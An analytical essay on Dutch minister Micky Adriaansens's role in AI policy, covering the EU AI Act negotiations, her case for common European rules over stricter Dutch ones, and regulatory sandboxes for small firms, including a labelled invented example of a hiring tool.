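# Micky Adriaansens on AI regulation and Dutch and European competitiveness

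## Adriaansens's role in Dutch AI policy

Micky Adriaansens (born 1964) is a Dutch politician who was Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy from 10 January 2022 to 2 July 2024, in Prime Minister Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet. She belongs to the People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD), a liberal-conservative party. She earlier worked in bankruptcy law and consultancy and managed health care organisations. From 2019 she sat in the Senate, where she chaired the health committee. In February 2025 she became chair of Nyenrode Business University.

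AI policy was part of Adriaansens's portfolio as minister. During her two and a half years in office, the European Union negotiated and adopted the AI Act, and she spoke for the Dutch government on how AI and its regulation would affect the economy. She wanted firms throughout the EU to face the same rules and small firms to get help complying with them. She also defended public spending on AI research and skills so that Europe could compete with the United States and China.

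### The division of work with Van Huffelen

No single Dutch minister was responsible for AI. The cabinet that took office in January 2022 included a state secretary, or junior minister, for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen of the social-liberal party D66, who worked from the Ministry of the Interior. On 8 March 2022, Van Huffelen, Adriaansens and the two justice ministers set out their responsibilities in a joint letter to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the Dutch House of Representatives. Van Huffelen would coordinate digital policy as a whole and protect public values such as privacy, non-discrimination and democracy, using the title "Minister for Digitalisation" abroad. Adriaansens would be responsible for the digital economy and its infrastructure, telecoms, innovation, the policy for attracting businesses to the Netherlands, and the European digital market. The justice ministers would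 handle cybersecurity and data protection, while the education and health ministries would remain responsible for digital technology in schools and hospitals.

The Eerste Kamer's *Alexandra van Huffelen*, a profile on the Dutch Senate's website, lists among van Huffelen's tasks the transparency of algorithms and the standards for them, in both government and society. The economy ministry, however, was partly responsible for policy on market power. In *Besluit van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, Adriaansens (2022) gave cartels, mergers and abuse of dominance to her state secretary, Hans Vijlbrief, but kept policy on digital platforms for herself, even where it touched competition.

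The AI Act concerned both the European market and fundamental rights, so both politicians dealt with it. In the Tweede Kamer's committee debate on AI of 25 January 2023 (*Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023), Adriaansens took the questions about market rules and Van Huffelen took the one about human rights assessments. When a member raised the AI treaty then being negotiated in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, Adriaansens pointed to the division of tasks and left the answer to Van Huffelen. If Adriaansens has little to say about discrimination by government algorithms, the most likely reason is that the subject was someone else's responsibility, so her silence is poor evidence of indifference.

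### How the AI Act works

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nine months before Adriaansens became minister. In a letter on the Eerste Kamer's website, the Dutch government said the proposal aimed to give citizens confidence in AI by ensuring that systems entering the European market are safe and respect fundamental rights. The proposal sets duties according to the risk of a system's intended use.

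The law bans a few uses of AI. One is social scoring, where an authority or firm rates people on their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated matters. Another is live facial recognition by the police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases.

High-risk AI is legal but carries the heaviest duties. It includes systems for sensitive decisions, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or supporting police work. Before selling such a system, the developer has to identify and reduce its risks, check the quality of the data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The organisation that uses it also has duties. The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI'*, an annex to a letter of October 2022, explained that under the draft the user must assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority for it.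 The developer must tell the user what the system can and cannot do, and the user must report back when risks appear in practice. A small company therefore takes on legal work even if it buys a high-risk system rather than building one.

Transparency duties apply to systems that may mislead people about what they are dealing with. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, unless this is obvious from the context. Adriaansens wondered aloud in the Tweede Kamer when exactly a person can be said to know that they are dealing with a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, has few or no new obligations.

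General-purpose AI models are hard to regulate by use, because the same large language model can draft a poem or sift job applications. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, traces the chapter on such models to changes that the Council and the Parliament made to the Commission's text. Developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and limit large-scale risks.

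Enforcement is split between national supervisors, which check the AI systems on their own markets, and the European AI Office, a part of the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models. A board of member state representatives is meant to coordinate the national authorities. In January 2023 Adriaansens could describe only the national supervisors and the board, because the AI Office was added to the design later. The Netherlands took a long time to set up its own supervision. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026) of 20 April 2026, nearly two years after she left office, a later cabinet was still presenting its plan for national supervision and inviting comments on the bill.

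Adriaansens was in office for nearly all the decisive stages of the AI Act. On 6 December 2022 the member states agreed on their common position in the Telecom Council, the meeting of EU ministers responsible for digital policy. Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2022) reported in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022* that the vote was unanimous and that the Netherlands was satisfied with how the text met its concerns. National governments could influence the text most at this stage, because afterwards the country holding the Council presidency negotiated with the Parliament on behalf of all 27. The two sides reached political agreement in December 2023, and the Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024. By then Adriaansens was a caretaker minister, because the Rutte cabinet had resigned in July 2023.

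The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a month after Adriaansens left office. No company had to comply with any part of it while she was minister, so her statements about the law's costs and benefits for firms were forecasts. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), members approved changes in June 2026 that were meant to simplify compliance for companies while keeping the main provisions. The act now applies in part and takes full effect in 2028.

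### The WRR report and the cabinet's reply

Besides the European proposal, Dutch AI policy had a second starting point in *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie*, a report of some 500 pages published in 2021 by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the cabinet on long-term questions. Its central claim is that AI is a "system technology", comparable to the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. Such technologies are used throughout society, and nobody can map their effects beforehand. A government that accepts this cannot deal with AI through one law. It has to keep working on it as the technology spreads, and its role grows over time.

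The WRR drew five lasting tasks for government from the history of the earlier technologies. The first is to give the public and officials a realistic picture of AI, free of doom and hype ("demystification"). The second is to create a suitable setting for the technology, including people trained to work with it ("contextualisation"). The third is to involve civil society ("engagement"). The other two are to make regulation that will last and to develop a considered position for the Netherlands abroad. The WRR then made ten recommendations, plus a closing one about how to organise AI policy within government.

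The cabinet took about a year to answer. Its reply, a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2022) of 7 October 2022, has six signatures, with Adriaansens's first and Van Huffelen's second. The signatories accepted that AI is a system technology and that it affects civil rights, the rule of law and values such as autonomy and fairness. They also stressed that AI's influence is not only negative, and that policy is about "increasing trust in AI systems and optimising opportunities". The Dutch government was to help bring about EU rules that set the same requirements for competing firms, and to press for both clear limits and room for businesses to innovate.

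The letter gives concrete examples of AI's opportunities, such as image recognition that helps doctors diagnose certain cancers, drones that inspect wind turbines, and software that reads text aloud for people with poor sight. It also repeats an estimate that AI could contribute up to 1.4 percent of GDP in economic growth a year. That estimate deserves some caution because it comes from the consultancy McKinsey, is an upper bound, and depends on AI being used successfully across the economy.

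In its measures against risk, the reply was fairly strict with the state itself. The cabinet promised a compulsory public register of the algorithms public bodies use, containing at least the high-risk ones, and a single framework of safeguards for their use. It also promised a supervisor for algorithms, to start in 2023, and more money for the data protection authority, whose work also covers companies. It left new rules for business largely to a European law that was still in draft.

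The cabinet did not follow all of the WRR's advice. The WRR had wanted the country to choose particular fields in which to develop AI, but the cabinet preferred to develop knowledge that many sectors could use. It answered the call for a broad legislative agenda by saying that it made little sense to decide in advance how to regulate, because the right instrument depends on the context and may be guidance, a subsidy or self-regulation instead of a law. It also declined to set up a separate national coordination centre for AI, a decision that opposition members later contested.

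### What the sources show about her own view

Most of the record on Adriaansens and AI comes from official papers, which vary considerably in how much they reflect her own views.

Adriaansens's spoken words are the best evidence of her personal convictions. The Tweede Kamer publishes an edited verbatim report of its committee debates, so the wording is close to what she said in the room, though it may not all be her own. In January 2023, members first put all their questions, the chair suspended the meeting for half an hour, and Adriaansens then answered subject by subject. The lists of programmes and budgets in such answers presumably come from her officials. Officials have less time to help when a member interrupts, often twice, because the minister has to respond on the spot. Her convictions are probably clearest where she speaks in the first person in such an exchange and goes further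 than the cabinet's papers.

Letters and written answers in her name are less directly her own words, because civil servants normally wrote the drafts, though she was answerable to parliament for every line. In the weeks before the Council meeting of December 2022, her ministry's Directie Europese en Internationale Zaken advised her in a cover note, *Oplegnota Geannoteerde Agenda Telecomraad 6 december 2022* (2022), that she could sign the letter on the Dutch position, on Van Huffelen's behalf as well. Answers to members' written questions went through a similar process. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024) contains questions about AI start-ups and supercomputers that the digital affairs committee sent her on 17 April 2024 and that she answered three weeks later.

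In a letter to the Tweede Kamer of 18 November 2022 introducing her strategy for the digital economy, Adriaansens called that economy "one of my priorities and responsibilities". Her ministry led the work on the strategy and she defended it, but it went to parliament only after the full council of ministers had decided on it. Even with the word "my", a letter like this is good evidence of the policy she chose to put forward but weaker evidence of what she would have written alone.

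Joint cabinet papers show the least about what any one signatory contributed. One example is the letter of March 2022 that set out the division of tasks. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Nota Hoofdlijnenbrief digitalisering* (2022), a briefing that officials wrote for Van Huffelen the day before the letter went out, officials had drafted the text over several weeks in close consultation with her. They had incorporated comments from other ministries, and a conversation with Adriaansens was planned for the final day. The letter does not show who asked for which sentence. Nor does the reply to the WRR, even though Adriaansens signed it first and the committee listed it simply as a letter from her. Van Weerdenburg, of the right-wing opposition party PVV, mocked the reply for needing six signatures.

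Some passages in joint papers reflected ideas from outside the cabinet. The Tweede Kamer, for example, had requested a duty to notify citizens about high-risk AI systems. In their report on the December 2022 Council meeting, Adriaansens and Van Huffelen wrote that the Netherlands had asked for this duty but that the other member states had not taken it up.

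## Common European rules and objections to extra Dutch ones

Adriaansens made her fullest case for common European AI rules in the committee debate of 25 January 2023. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 asked how AI could make the Netherlands more self-reliant, for example towards China. According to the Tweede Kamer's report of the debate, Adriaansens answered that the first step was close cooperation within Europe, through both investment and regulation.

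Adriaansens argued that Europe is strong when the same rules apply throughout the Union. The AI Act provides those rules, and AI systems from outside the EU must meet them too. Europe thereby sets its own standard, which she thought it could be very good at and where it was already ahead. In her view, the regulation therefore strengthens the European AI market. She called this a very important pillar of the government's policy.

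Adriaansens did not explain how a common standard would strengthen the market. One possible reason is scale, since a company that meets one set of requirements can sell in 27 countries without studying 27 laws. Another is trust, since customers may buy sooner if they know that a product has to be safe. The cabinet had warned in its October 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer that society does not automatically embrace a technology like AI. However, an American company that complies gains the same large market and trust. Common rules stop foreign competitors from undercutting European firms by skipping safeguards, but they do not give European firms a lead.

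Perhaps for that reason, Adriaansens never relied on regulation alone. When Van Weerdenburg accused the cabinet of inaction, Adriaansens listed its spending on research and education, then turned to regulation and said the government was following "both tracks". Her strategy for the digital economy also included both. She described the law and the subsidies as serving the same economic aim, and did not present the subsidies as compensation for the burden of the law.

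### The exchange about human rights

Dekker-Abdulaziz welcomed the minister's praise for European regulation and asked whether the AI Act would punish a country such as the Netherlands for wanting to protect human rights better than other member states.

Adriaansens called herself a great advocate of equality in Europe. She said that human rights were a noble aim and that it was tempting to do a little more for them, just as the Netherlands had very high ambitions on climate. But she thought this was "very harmful" to the country's position in the long run. She said the Netherlands should not let ambition lead it to tighten its own rules too readily. She wanted it to play a very active part in Europe and bring other countries along.

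She gave no example of an AI company that had left because of a Dutch rule, and no estimate of the cost. The comparison with climate is also weak, because a country that cuts its emissions faster than its neighbours bears the cost alone but shares the benefit with the whole world, while most of the benefit of protecting residents better against unfair algorithms stays at home. A country therefore has more reason to act alone on algorithms than on climate.

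Adriaansens left the legal question unanswered. Two of her successors in government addressed it in a letter of 21 August 2025, which the Tweede Kamer published as *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Economy minister Vincent Karremans, also of the VVD, and State Secretary Eddie van Marum wrote that the AI Act applies directly in every member state and so prevents countries from adopting stricter or conflicting rules. The final act does allow some exceptions, for instance for stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, and for rules that protect workers better. Otherwise, it largely prevents the extra national rules that Adriaansens had advised against.

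Dekker-Abdulaziz was not satisfied. She said human rights were vital as well as noble, and asked what the country would do if a private company released an AI system for insurance that excluded people. Adriaansens replied that, under the design at the time, the national supervisor would intervene, could take measures and could raise the matter with the European AI Board, made up of member state representatives. She added that the government would have to watch critically whether this worked.

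This remedy comes only after people have been refused insurance. Adriaansens recognised the same problem for people who do not realise they are talking to a chatbot. She said they could complain to the supervisor, but it would be better to settle such things beforehand. The final AI Act does some of this for insurance by classing AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, so developers have to look for such problems before they sell a system. Van Huffelen also pointed out in the debate that privacy law and the ban on discrimination already applied, whatever happened to the AI Act.

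In her answer, Adriaansens praised the European rules and straight afterwards objected to differences between countries. The complaint that regulation slows innovation came from her party colleague Queeny Rajkowski, who wanted ethical rules at European level, partly because rules that apply only in the Netherlands create bureaucracy and hold back innovation. A short search in Dutch and English found no interview or speech in which Adriaansens said that AI regulation slows innovation, though a longer one might.

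Rajkowski also explained how a European standard might spread. She said the Netherlands could never match American and Chinese spending, so it should build on its strengths, including its values, and convince Brussels. Those values would then spread around the world through the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt EU rules because the European market is too large to ignore. Adriaansens did not use the term, but her idea of a European standard depends on something similar.

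### Human-centred and trustworthy AI

Adriaansens wanted to spread the standard of "human-centred AI". In the debate, she admitted that this was yet another buzzword and said she always tried to translate it simply, as AI that is explainable, clear and safe, and that protects people's rights. In joint written answers of 13 March 2023, published by the Tweede Kamer as *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2023), she and Van Huffelen defined it in almost the same way, as AI that is safe and transparent and respects fundamental rights. They also mentioned 22 "ELSA labs", where researchers study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI and help companies to apply it.

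The government was also promoting this idea outside the EU. Adriaansens told the committee that it was seeking support for human-centred AI among other countries, discussing standards with the United States in the Trade and Technology Council, and contributing to OECD and UNESCO work on AI ethics. The government was therefore already practising the persuasion she offered as an alternative to stricter Dutch rules, although she did not say what it had achieved.

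In April 2024, members of the centrist party NSC asked Adriaansens how she defined "trustworthy AI" and what measurable conditions that included. In her written answers to the Tweede Kamer, she referred to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements are meant to prevent a system's output from causing problems for health, safety or fundamental rights, which is what makes the system trustworthy. She declined to give general measurable conditions because AI has too many different uses.

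That refusal is partly reasonable, because an error rate that is acceptable in software that reads medical scans may not be acceptable in software that ranks job applicants. But her definition mainly describes what developers and users must do, and a company can do all of it and still sell a system that treats some group unfairly. Supervisors will therefore have little to test against unless somebody sets measurable conditions for each use. The definition also leaves out AI that is not high-risk.

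Adriaansens acknowledged some of these difficulties elsewhere in the same answers. She wrote that it was not always clear which standards applied to algorithms, that design choices were checked too little, and that some systems were too opaque to check properly. She expected the AI Act and its supervisors to help.

### Value alignment and the motions of March 2023

Rajkowski had also asked the minister, on behalf of the VVD and the Party for the Animals, to promote "value alignment" in Europe. She described this as ensuring that advanced AI always acts on values people consider important, and she wanted ethical guidance to come before a technique reached the market. Adriaansens thanked her for an "innovative suggestion" and promised to take it into the EU's decision-making. She said it would be good to see whether some form of value alignment was possible and how best to shape it.

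Value alignment was already an established research problem by then, but nobody had a method that could guarantee it in an advanced system. A law can require developers to test how a model behaves, but not to use a technique that does not exist. The timing was also awkward, because the member states had agreed their common position on the AI Act seven weeks earlier. Her answer shows only that she was open to the idea.

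The Tweede Kamer returned to the subject in a short plenary debate on 28 March 2023, recorded in *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, where Adriaansens responded to three motions. Van Weerdenburg and the independent member Van Haga wanted the national coordination centre for AI that the WRR had recommended. Adriaansens shared the aim but advised the house to vote against the proposal, because ministries, supervisors and the members of the Dutch AI Coalition, a network of over 500 organisations, were already coordinating. Van Weerdenburg replied that the centre was meant to push the ministries to act, and that they could hardly push themselves. Adriaansens did not change her advice but agreed to monitor whether the existing structure worked.

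Rajkowski's motion dealt with the years before the AI Act would apply. Alarmed by recent chatbot incidents, including a suicide in Belgium reported in a newspaper, she asked the cabinet to list the harm AI could do to Dutch society and to ask organisations how they were already taking responsibility for reducing the risks. Adriaansens said she shared these concerns and saw "large risks" if people did not handle AI well. She left the motion to the judgement of the house, which is how a Dutch minister signals that she has no objection. She did the same with a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz for a broad vision on generative AI. The cabinet published that vision in January 2024.

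Her response to Rajkowski's motion fits her position in the January debate. Until the European rules applied, the government would talk to companies about their responsibilities and would not write a temporary Dutch AI law. It did not rule out further measures. In their joint answers two weeks earlier, Adriaansens and Van Huffelen had promised to consider what else was needed if existing rules fell short, but they did not say whether new measures would be Dutch or European.

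### Supervising general-purpose models from Brussels

Adriaansens wanted the EU to enforce the rules for general-purpose models as well as make them. In her answers of May 2024 she wrote that the cabinet had worked hard for this during the negotiations, together with other countries. These models are large and complex and can affect the whole Union. Supervising them takes specialist knowledge and sufficient funds, so it made sense to bring both together in the European AI Office. The office's extra funding came from the existing EU budget, so the Dutch treasury paid nothing more.

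Her case for a central office is more convincing than her general one because it does not depend on rules creating a stronger market. Without such an office, 27 authorities would be competing for the same few experts, and a developer could hope for a lenient regulator. But splitting supervision between European and national authorities creates a new boundary. If an insurer uses a system built on a large language model and the system rejects applicants, the cause may lie in the model, which the AI Office supervises, or in what the insurer's supplier did with it, which a national authority supervises. Adriaansens expected the AI Office to work closely with the member states, but her letter did not discuss such cases.

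### What the argument assumes

European rules create a level playing field only if supervisors in every country enforce them with similar vigour, and the AI Board does not inspect companies itself. Adriaansens acknowledged the difficulty of enforcement in January 2023, when Dekker-Abdulaziz asked about ChatGPT and copyright. She answered that the rules were clear and applied to ChatGPT too, but that how to apply them in practice was less clear. She asked whether anyone could see everything that was going on and where people could report it.

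The Dutch record since then gives some reason for doubt, as the cabinet was still inviting comments on its supervision bill in April 2026. A written Tweede Kamer question to the government in the 2023–2024 session raised the same gap: the AI Act would not apply in full for years, while it might be desirable to intervene immediately against organisations releasing large language models. The Volt politician Laurens Dassen goes further in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, arguing that AI is developing orders of magnitude faster than legislation, institutions and democratic control can follow. His criticism applies to slow Dutch rules as much as to slow European ones, so it does not settle which level should regulate, though it does count against waiting for all the other member states.

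The second assumption is that foreign companies will comply. The best evidence for it is in a cabinet letter of 12 December 2025, which the Tweede Kamer published as *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025). The cabinet noted that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and took this as a sign of the Brussels effect. However, Mistral is French, so its signature is not evidence of foreign compliance. The code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures suggest that some large American developers want to stay on good terms with the European regulator, but they do not show that these companies follow the same rules elsewhere, which a worldwide standard would require.

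Governments outside Europe have become less receptive too. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Six months later, Karremans and Van Marum conceded that the EU's position as a setter of norms had become less self-evident. Adriaansens made her argument in January 2023, before these developments, but it always depended on others adopting Europe's standards.

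### Criticism from both sides

Critics concerned about rights object that a gap in a common rule applies in every member state. In the January debate Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether the exceptions for police and border control would extend to the human rights assessment. If the EU text is weak on such a point, a member state that is not allowed to set stricter rules must accept it until the others agree to a change. Adriaansens's answer was to persuade the other governments, but the Dutch attempt to secure a duty to notify citizens about high-risk AI had failed the month before.

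Other critics dispute that regulation comes at the expense of innovation. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Brando and colleagues (2025) ask whether a technology that systematically violates rights counts as innovation at all. Two of the four authors work for the classified advertising group Adevinta, so this view also has supporters in business. However, this is a position paper, and redefining innovation does not help a small company estimate its compliance costs. *Experimenting to regulate* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, leaves open whether AI innovation and regulation can reinforce each other, a question Adriaansens had treated as settled three years earlier. The article recommends experiments that try out new solutions and test the regulation at the same time.

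Businesses mostly criticise how heavy the rules are. In two reports for the EU institutions in 2024, the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi argued that European regulation had become too complex and uncertain. By the summer of 2025, as TNW reported in *‘Europe is not the US’* (2025), Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and Bosch's chief executive Stefan Hartung were calling for the AI Act to be postponed. CCIA Europe, a lobbying group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, was also calling for a delay.

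Adriaansens's argument for a level playing field offers little guidance on how strict the rules should be, since both light and heavy rules can apply equally to everyone. Common rules also do little to help a European start-up compete with an American one that first grows large at home, where the AI Act does not apply, and pays for compliance later, when it can afford to. The European company has to pay from the start. This is a stronger objection to her position than the general complaint that rules slow innovation, because it concerns the level playing field she wants to protect.

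### Minimal regulation and the delay of the AI Act

Later Dutch cabinets kept the commitment to common rules but put more weight on limiting them. In August 2025 Karremans and Van Marum argued for "minimal regulation" that offers legal protection and trust and leaves room for innovation. They wrote that the EU had focused on regulating digital technology in recent years and paid too little attention to innovation. Yet they defended the AI Act on much the same grounds as Adriaansens had, saying that it creates trust, strengthens the internal market and makes demands only where a system can pose concrete risks. They differed from her mainly in tone, presenting European regulation as something to keep as small as its purpose allows rather than as a source of economic strength.

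By December 2025 the cabinet was asking for simpler European rules that still achieved their aims. It also wanted Europe to present itself to the world by investing in trustworthy AI rather than through restrictive regulation. The European Commission had published its simplification proposals in November, and the cabinet was still assessing them.

The Commission proposed to postpone the duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and insurance, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date would move from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. These standards turn the act's general requirements into something a company can test, work that Adriaansens had left to others by refusing to give general measurable conditions. The Commission also wanted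 the AI Office to supervise more AI systems directly where the same company makes both the system and the underlying model. Parliament approved changes in June 2026, with full effect now due in 2028.

Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU's AI Power Play*, before these proposals, that deregulation could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a setter of norms. If she is right, the delay weakens the part of Adriaansens's argument that depends on other countries taking the European standard seriously. It does less harm to the level playing field, since every company in the Union gets the same extra time. The people in Dekker-Abdulaziz's insurance example are worse off, because on the Commission's proposed timetable the high-risk duties for insurers' AI would begin almost five years after Dekker-Abdulaziz gave the example. Until then, people who lose out have to rely mainly on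 privacy and equal treatment law.

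## Helping small firms comply with the rules

Complying with the same rules costs a small firm more in proportion to its sales than a large one, because documenting an AI system and checking its data take much the same work whether the developer has ten customers or ten thousand. In the committee debate of January 2023, Adriaansens wanted supervisors to help small firms meet the standards, mainly through regulatory sandboxes, but did not ask for lower standards for them.

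### The sandbox as Adriaansens described it

Rajkowski had asked how work on the sandboxes was going. According to the Tweede Kamer's report of the debate, Adriaansens called the government "a believer" in them and said they could connect AI policy with small businesses. She described a sandbox as an agreement between a supervisor and an AI developer to work out hard questions about complying with the law. Each question would lead to a compulsory report, which the government would share to build up a "body of knowledge" that companies outside the sandbox could use.

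Her argument depends heavily on that last step, because a published answer can help every firm with the same problem, not only those in the sandbox. Adriaansens said the Netherlands had worked hard in the Council negotiations for changes that would make it easier to learn from sandboxes, but she did not describe the changes.

The adopted AI Act does part of what she wanted. It required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2026, as *From Blueprint to Reality* (2025), a report from the Brussels AI institute FARI, explains. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the procedure. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, the developer builds and tests the system for a limited period under the authority's guidance, and an exit report records the results and lessons.

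The exit report is compulsory, but the authority may publish it only if the developer agrees. A developer may well refuse if the report reveals how the product works or what was wrong with it. Authorities must also publish annual reports or summaries of them, but these may be too general for a firm with a specific question.

Small firms take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. They also get priority, although this does not guarantee even eligible firms a place. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer in May 2024, Adriaansens noted that priority applies only to SMEs that meet the admission conditions and selection criteria.

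### An invented example: a hiring tool

Suppose a twelve-person firm in Zwolle sells software that ranks job applications for warehouses, and its tests suggest that the software ranks people with foreign surnames too low. To measure the problem properly, the firm needs data on applicants' ethnic origin, which privacy law normally forbids it to process. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only under strict safeguards and if other data will not do, and the firm cannot tell whether its plan qualifies.

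The firm applies to the Dutch sandbox and gets a place. Under the cabinet's current plan, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, would supervise it. The firm and the AP agree on which tests the firm will run, how long they will last and how the data will be protected. The AP might advise the firm to try artificial data first and to use real data on origin only if that fails. The sandbox supplies no data, so the firm has to find volunteers or a willing customer to provide them.

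The firm leaves the sandbox with an answer from the authority that will later supervise it. It can use the exit report to show that it complies, and supervisors must take the report positively into account. The firm also cannot be fined under the AI Act for breaches in the sandbox if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

For a firm this small, that protection is worth less than it may seem. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is 15 million euros or 3 percent of annual turnover, and for an SME the lower amount applies. With a turnover of 2 million euros, the firm risks a fine of at most 60,000 euros. It may gain more from being able to tell a cautious customer that the AP has looked at the tool.

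The sandbox does not approve the tool, so the firm still has to meet all the high-risk duties, including monitoring the tool after selling it, and assess for itself whether it complies. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (20 April 2026), a letter on national supervision, the developer's own assessment is enough for hiring systems. The sandbox may therefore be the only time an outsider examines the tool before it reaches the market.

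Customers still have their own duties. From December 2027, certain organisations must carry out a test before using high-risk AI, as Monterie reported in *AP waarschuwt* (2026). This would apply to a municipality that bought the tool, because the act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

Applicants harmed by the tool during a test can still claim compensation from the firm under ordinary liability law, and the ban on discrimination applies throughout. The firm is safe from privacy fines only if the privacy supervisor took an active part and gave guidance that the firm followed. Having the AP as its contact does not guarantee this protection, because the cabinet wants the AP to keep its AI supervision independent of its privacy supervision. Once the firm leaves the sandbox, it can be fined for new breaches like any other company.

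### Fear of error and the court tool

A sandbox is useful when the law is unclear, but in the January debate Rajkowski said that organisations also do not dare to do things the law allows. Someone had told her about developing an AI tool to relieve judges of simple cases. The developer had approval at every level, up to the supervisor, and privacy law allowed the use of the data for experiments. But the organisations that held the data refused to share it because they feared that something would leak and they would be blamed. Rajkowski said she knew many such cases.

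Adriaansens agreed and said she understood the reluctance. Someone who is unsure may prefer to do nothing, because that way they at least do nothing wrong, while the benefits of sharing are more distant and less personal. She thought it a waste when something was possible in theory but did not happen. She suggested taking such examples to the supervisor, which could give more "comfort" about what was allowed. She had discussed this with the AP, which saw a role for itself. The Dutch AI Coalition might also spread knowledge.

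Her explanation is more convincing than her remedy. An organisation that shares data takes a risk for somebody else's product, and it is not fined if it refuses. Reassurance reduces the risk but gives the organisation no reason of its own to share. In Rajkowski's account, the developer already had the supervisor's approval and still got no data. Further reassurance might have helped if the supervisor had given it in writing, directly to the organisations holding the data.

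The case is also an anecdote about an unnamed developer, and caution may have been sensible, because court files contain intimate details about people who never agreed to have them used to train software. Van Huffelen warned the committee about what can go wrong with government data, citing the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. She mentioned an advice desk that the government had set up for organisations unsure whether they may share data.

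Adriaansens said there were real barriers as well as fear, because often only the holder of the data decides who gets access. She wanted the EU's Data Act, then still under negotiation, to give users of cloud services and connected devices a clearer right to use their data. Holders can't simply refuse access when users have a legal right to it, but this right would not have given access to court files. The AI Act's sandbox rules allow developers to reuse personal data for certain public purposes, such as health care and better public services, but they would not have solved the problem either, because they do not oblige anyone to hand the data over.

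### Guidance and digital innovation hubs

Many small firms will buy AI rather than develop it. They depend on general guidance, because sandboxes are mainly for developers. In April 2024 VVD members asked whether AI start-ups and growing firms were getting enough support to comply with the rules. Adriaansens replied that the government was preparing clear information for both developers and users. Supervisors would advise companies in the sectors they knew and use the sandbox outcomes to explain the rules better. She did not say whether the existing support was sufficient.

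The European digital innovation hubs offer more practical help. These are publicly funded centres where small firms can get training and try out technology before investing in it. In January 2023 Adriaansens mentioned them among the projects that the Netherlands and the European Commission financed jointly. In her answers of May 2024 she referred only to regional hubs for reaching SMEs.

Her successors continued the programme. In a question session in the Tweede Kamer on 27 May 2025, economy minister Dirk Beljaarts put the funding at 10 million euros from the Netherlands and 10 million from the EU (*Vragen Sneller*). Karremans wrote that the five Dutch hubs had just begun a new assignment for 2026 to 2028, focused on AI and cybersecurity (*Beantwoording vragen over 'Fiche*, 2026). The hubs also help firms find funding.

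The hubs mainly help firms adopt AI, and nobody has yet shown how well they do it. Karremans acknowledged that existing measurements track how digitally advanced small firms are but include no direct indicators of impact, such as labour productivity. The hubs were still developing a way to measure impact.

### Places, lessons and independence

Older sandboxes give an idea of how many firms can take part. The British financial regulator, which opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2016, received 146 applications in its first two rounds, each lasting six months. It accepted 50 firms, and 41 of them tested their products. The Norwegian data protection authority, whose sandbox deals with AI and privacy, chose four projects from 25 applications in its first round.

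Adriaansens reported in May 2024 that the Netherlands had 800 active AI start-ups. At the British rate of 50 firms a year, admitting each of them once would take 16 years. Most will never need a place, since many build low-risk systems, but the limited capacity makes the published lessons important.

The British sandbox seems to have helped its participants. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering than comparable firms outside. But the regulator chose the participants, so they may already have been more promising. Participants could also test products on real customers under a restricted licence, whereas the Dutch plan for AI offers only legal and technical advice.

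The Norwegian authority comes closer to Adriaansens's idea because it publishes a report on each project. One project concerned the national welfare agency, which wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. According to the report, the agency had a legal basis for using the finished tool, but it was uncertain whether the law allowed the agency to train a model on people's data. Other public bodies can learn from that without entering the sandbox. appliedAI Institute's *Policy Brief AI Regulatory Sandbox* recommends public exit reports for the same reason, along with a European information portal. It also recommends that authorities select socially relevant cases where the law is uncertain. That would produce more useful lessons, but it could exclude a small firm with an ordinary question.

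Working closely with firms may also make supervisors less critical. In its letter of April 2026, the Dutch cabinet said it expects them to be flexible and friendly to innovation inside the sandbox, although they cannot suspend any rules. If the AP advises the Zwolle firm on its bias test and the tool later proves discriminatory, the AP has to investigate a method it helped to design. Publishing the advice would let outsiders judge it, but here too the firm has to consent. The British and Norwegian figures do not show whether supervisors treat former participants more leniently.

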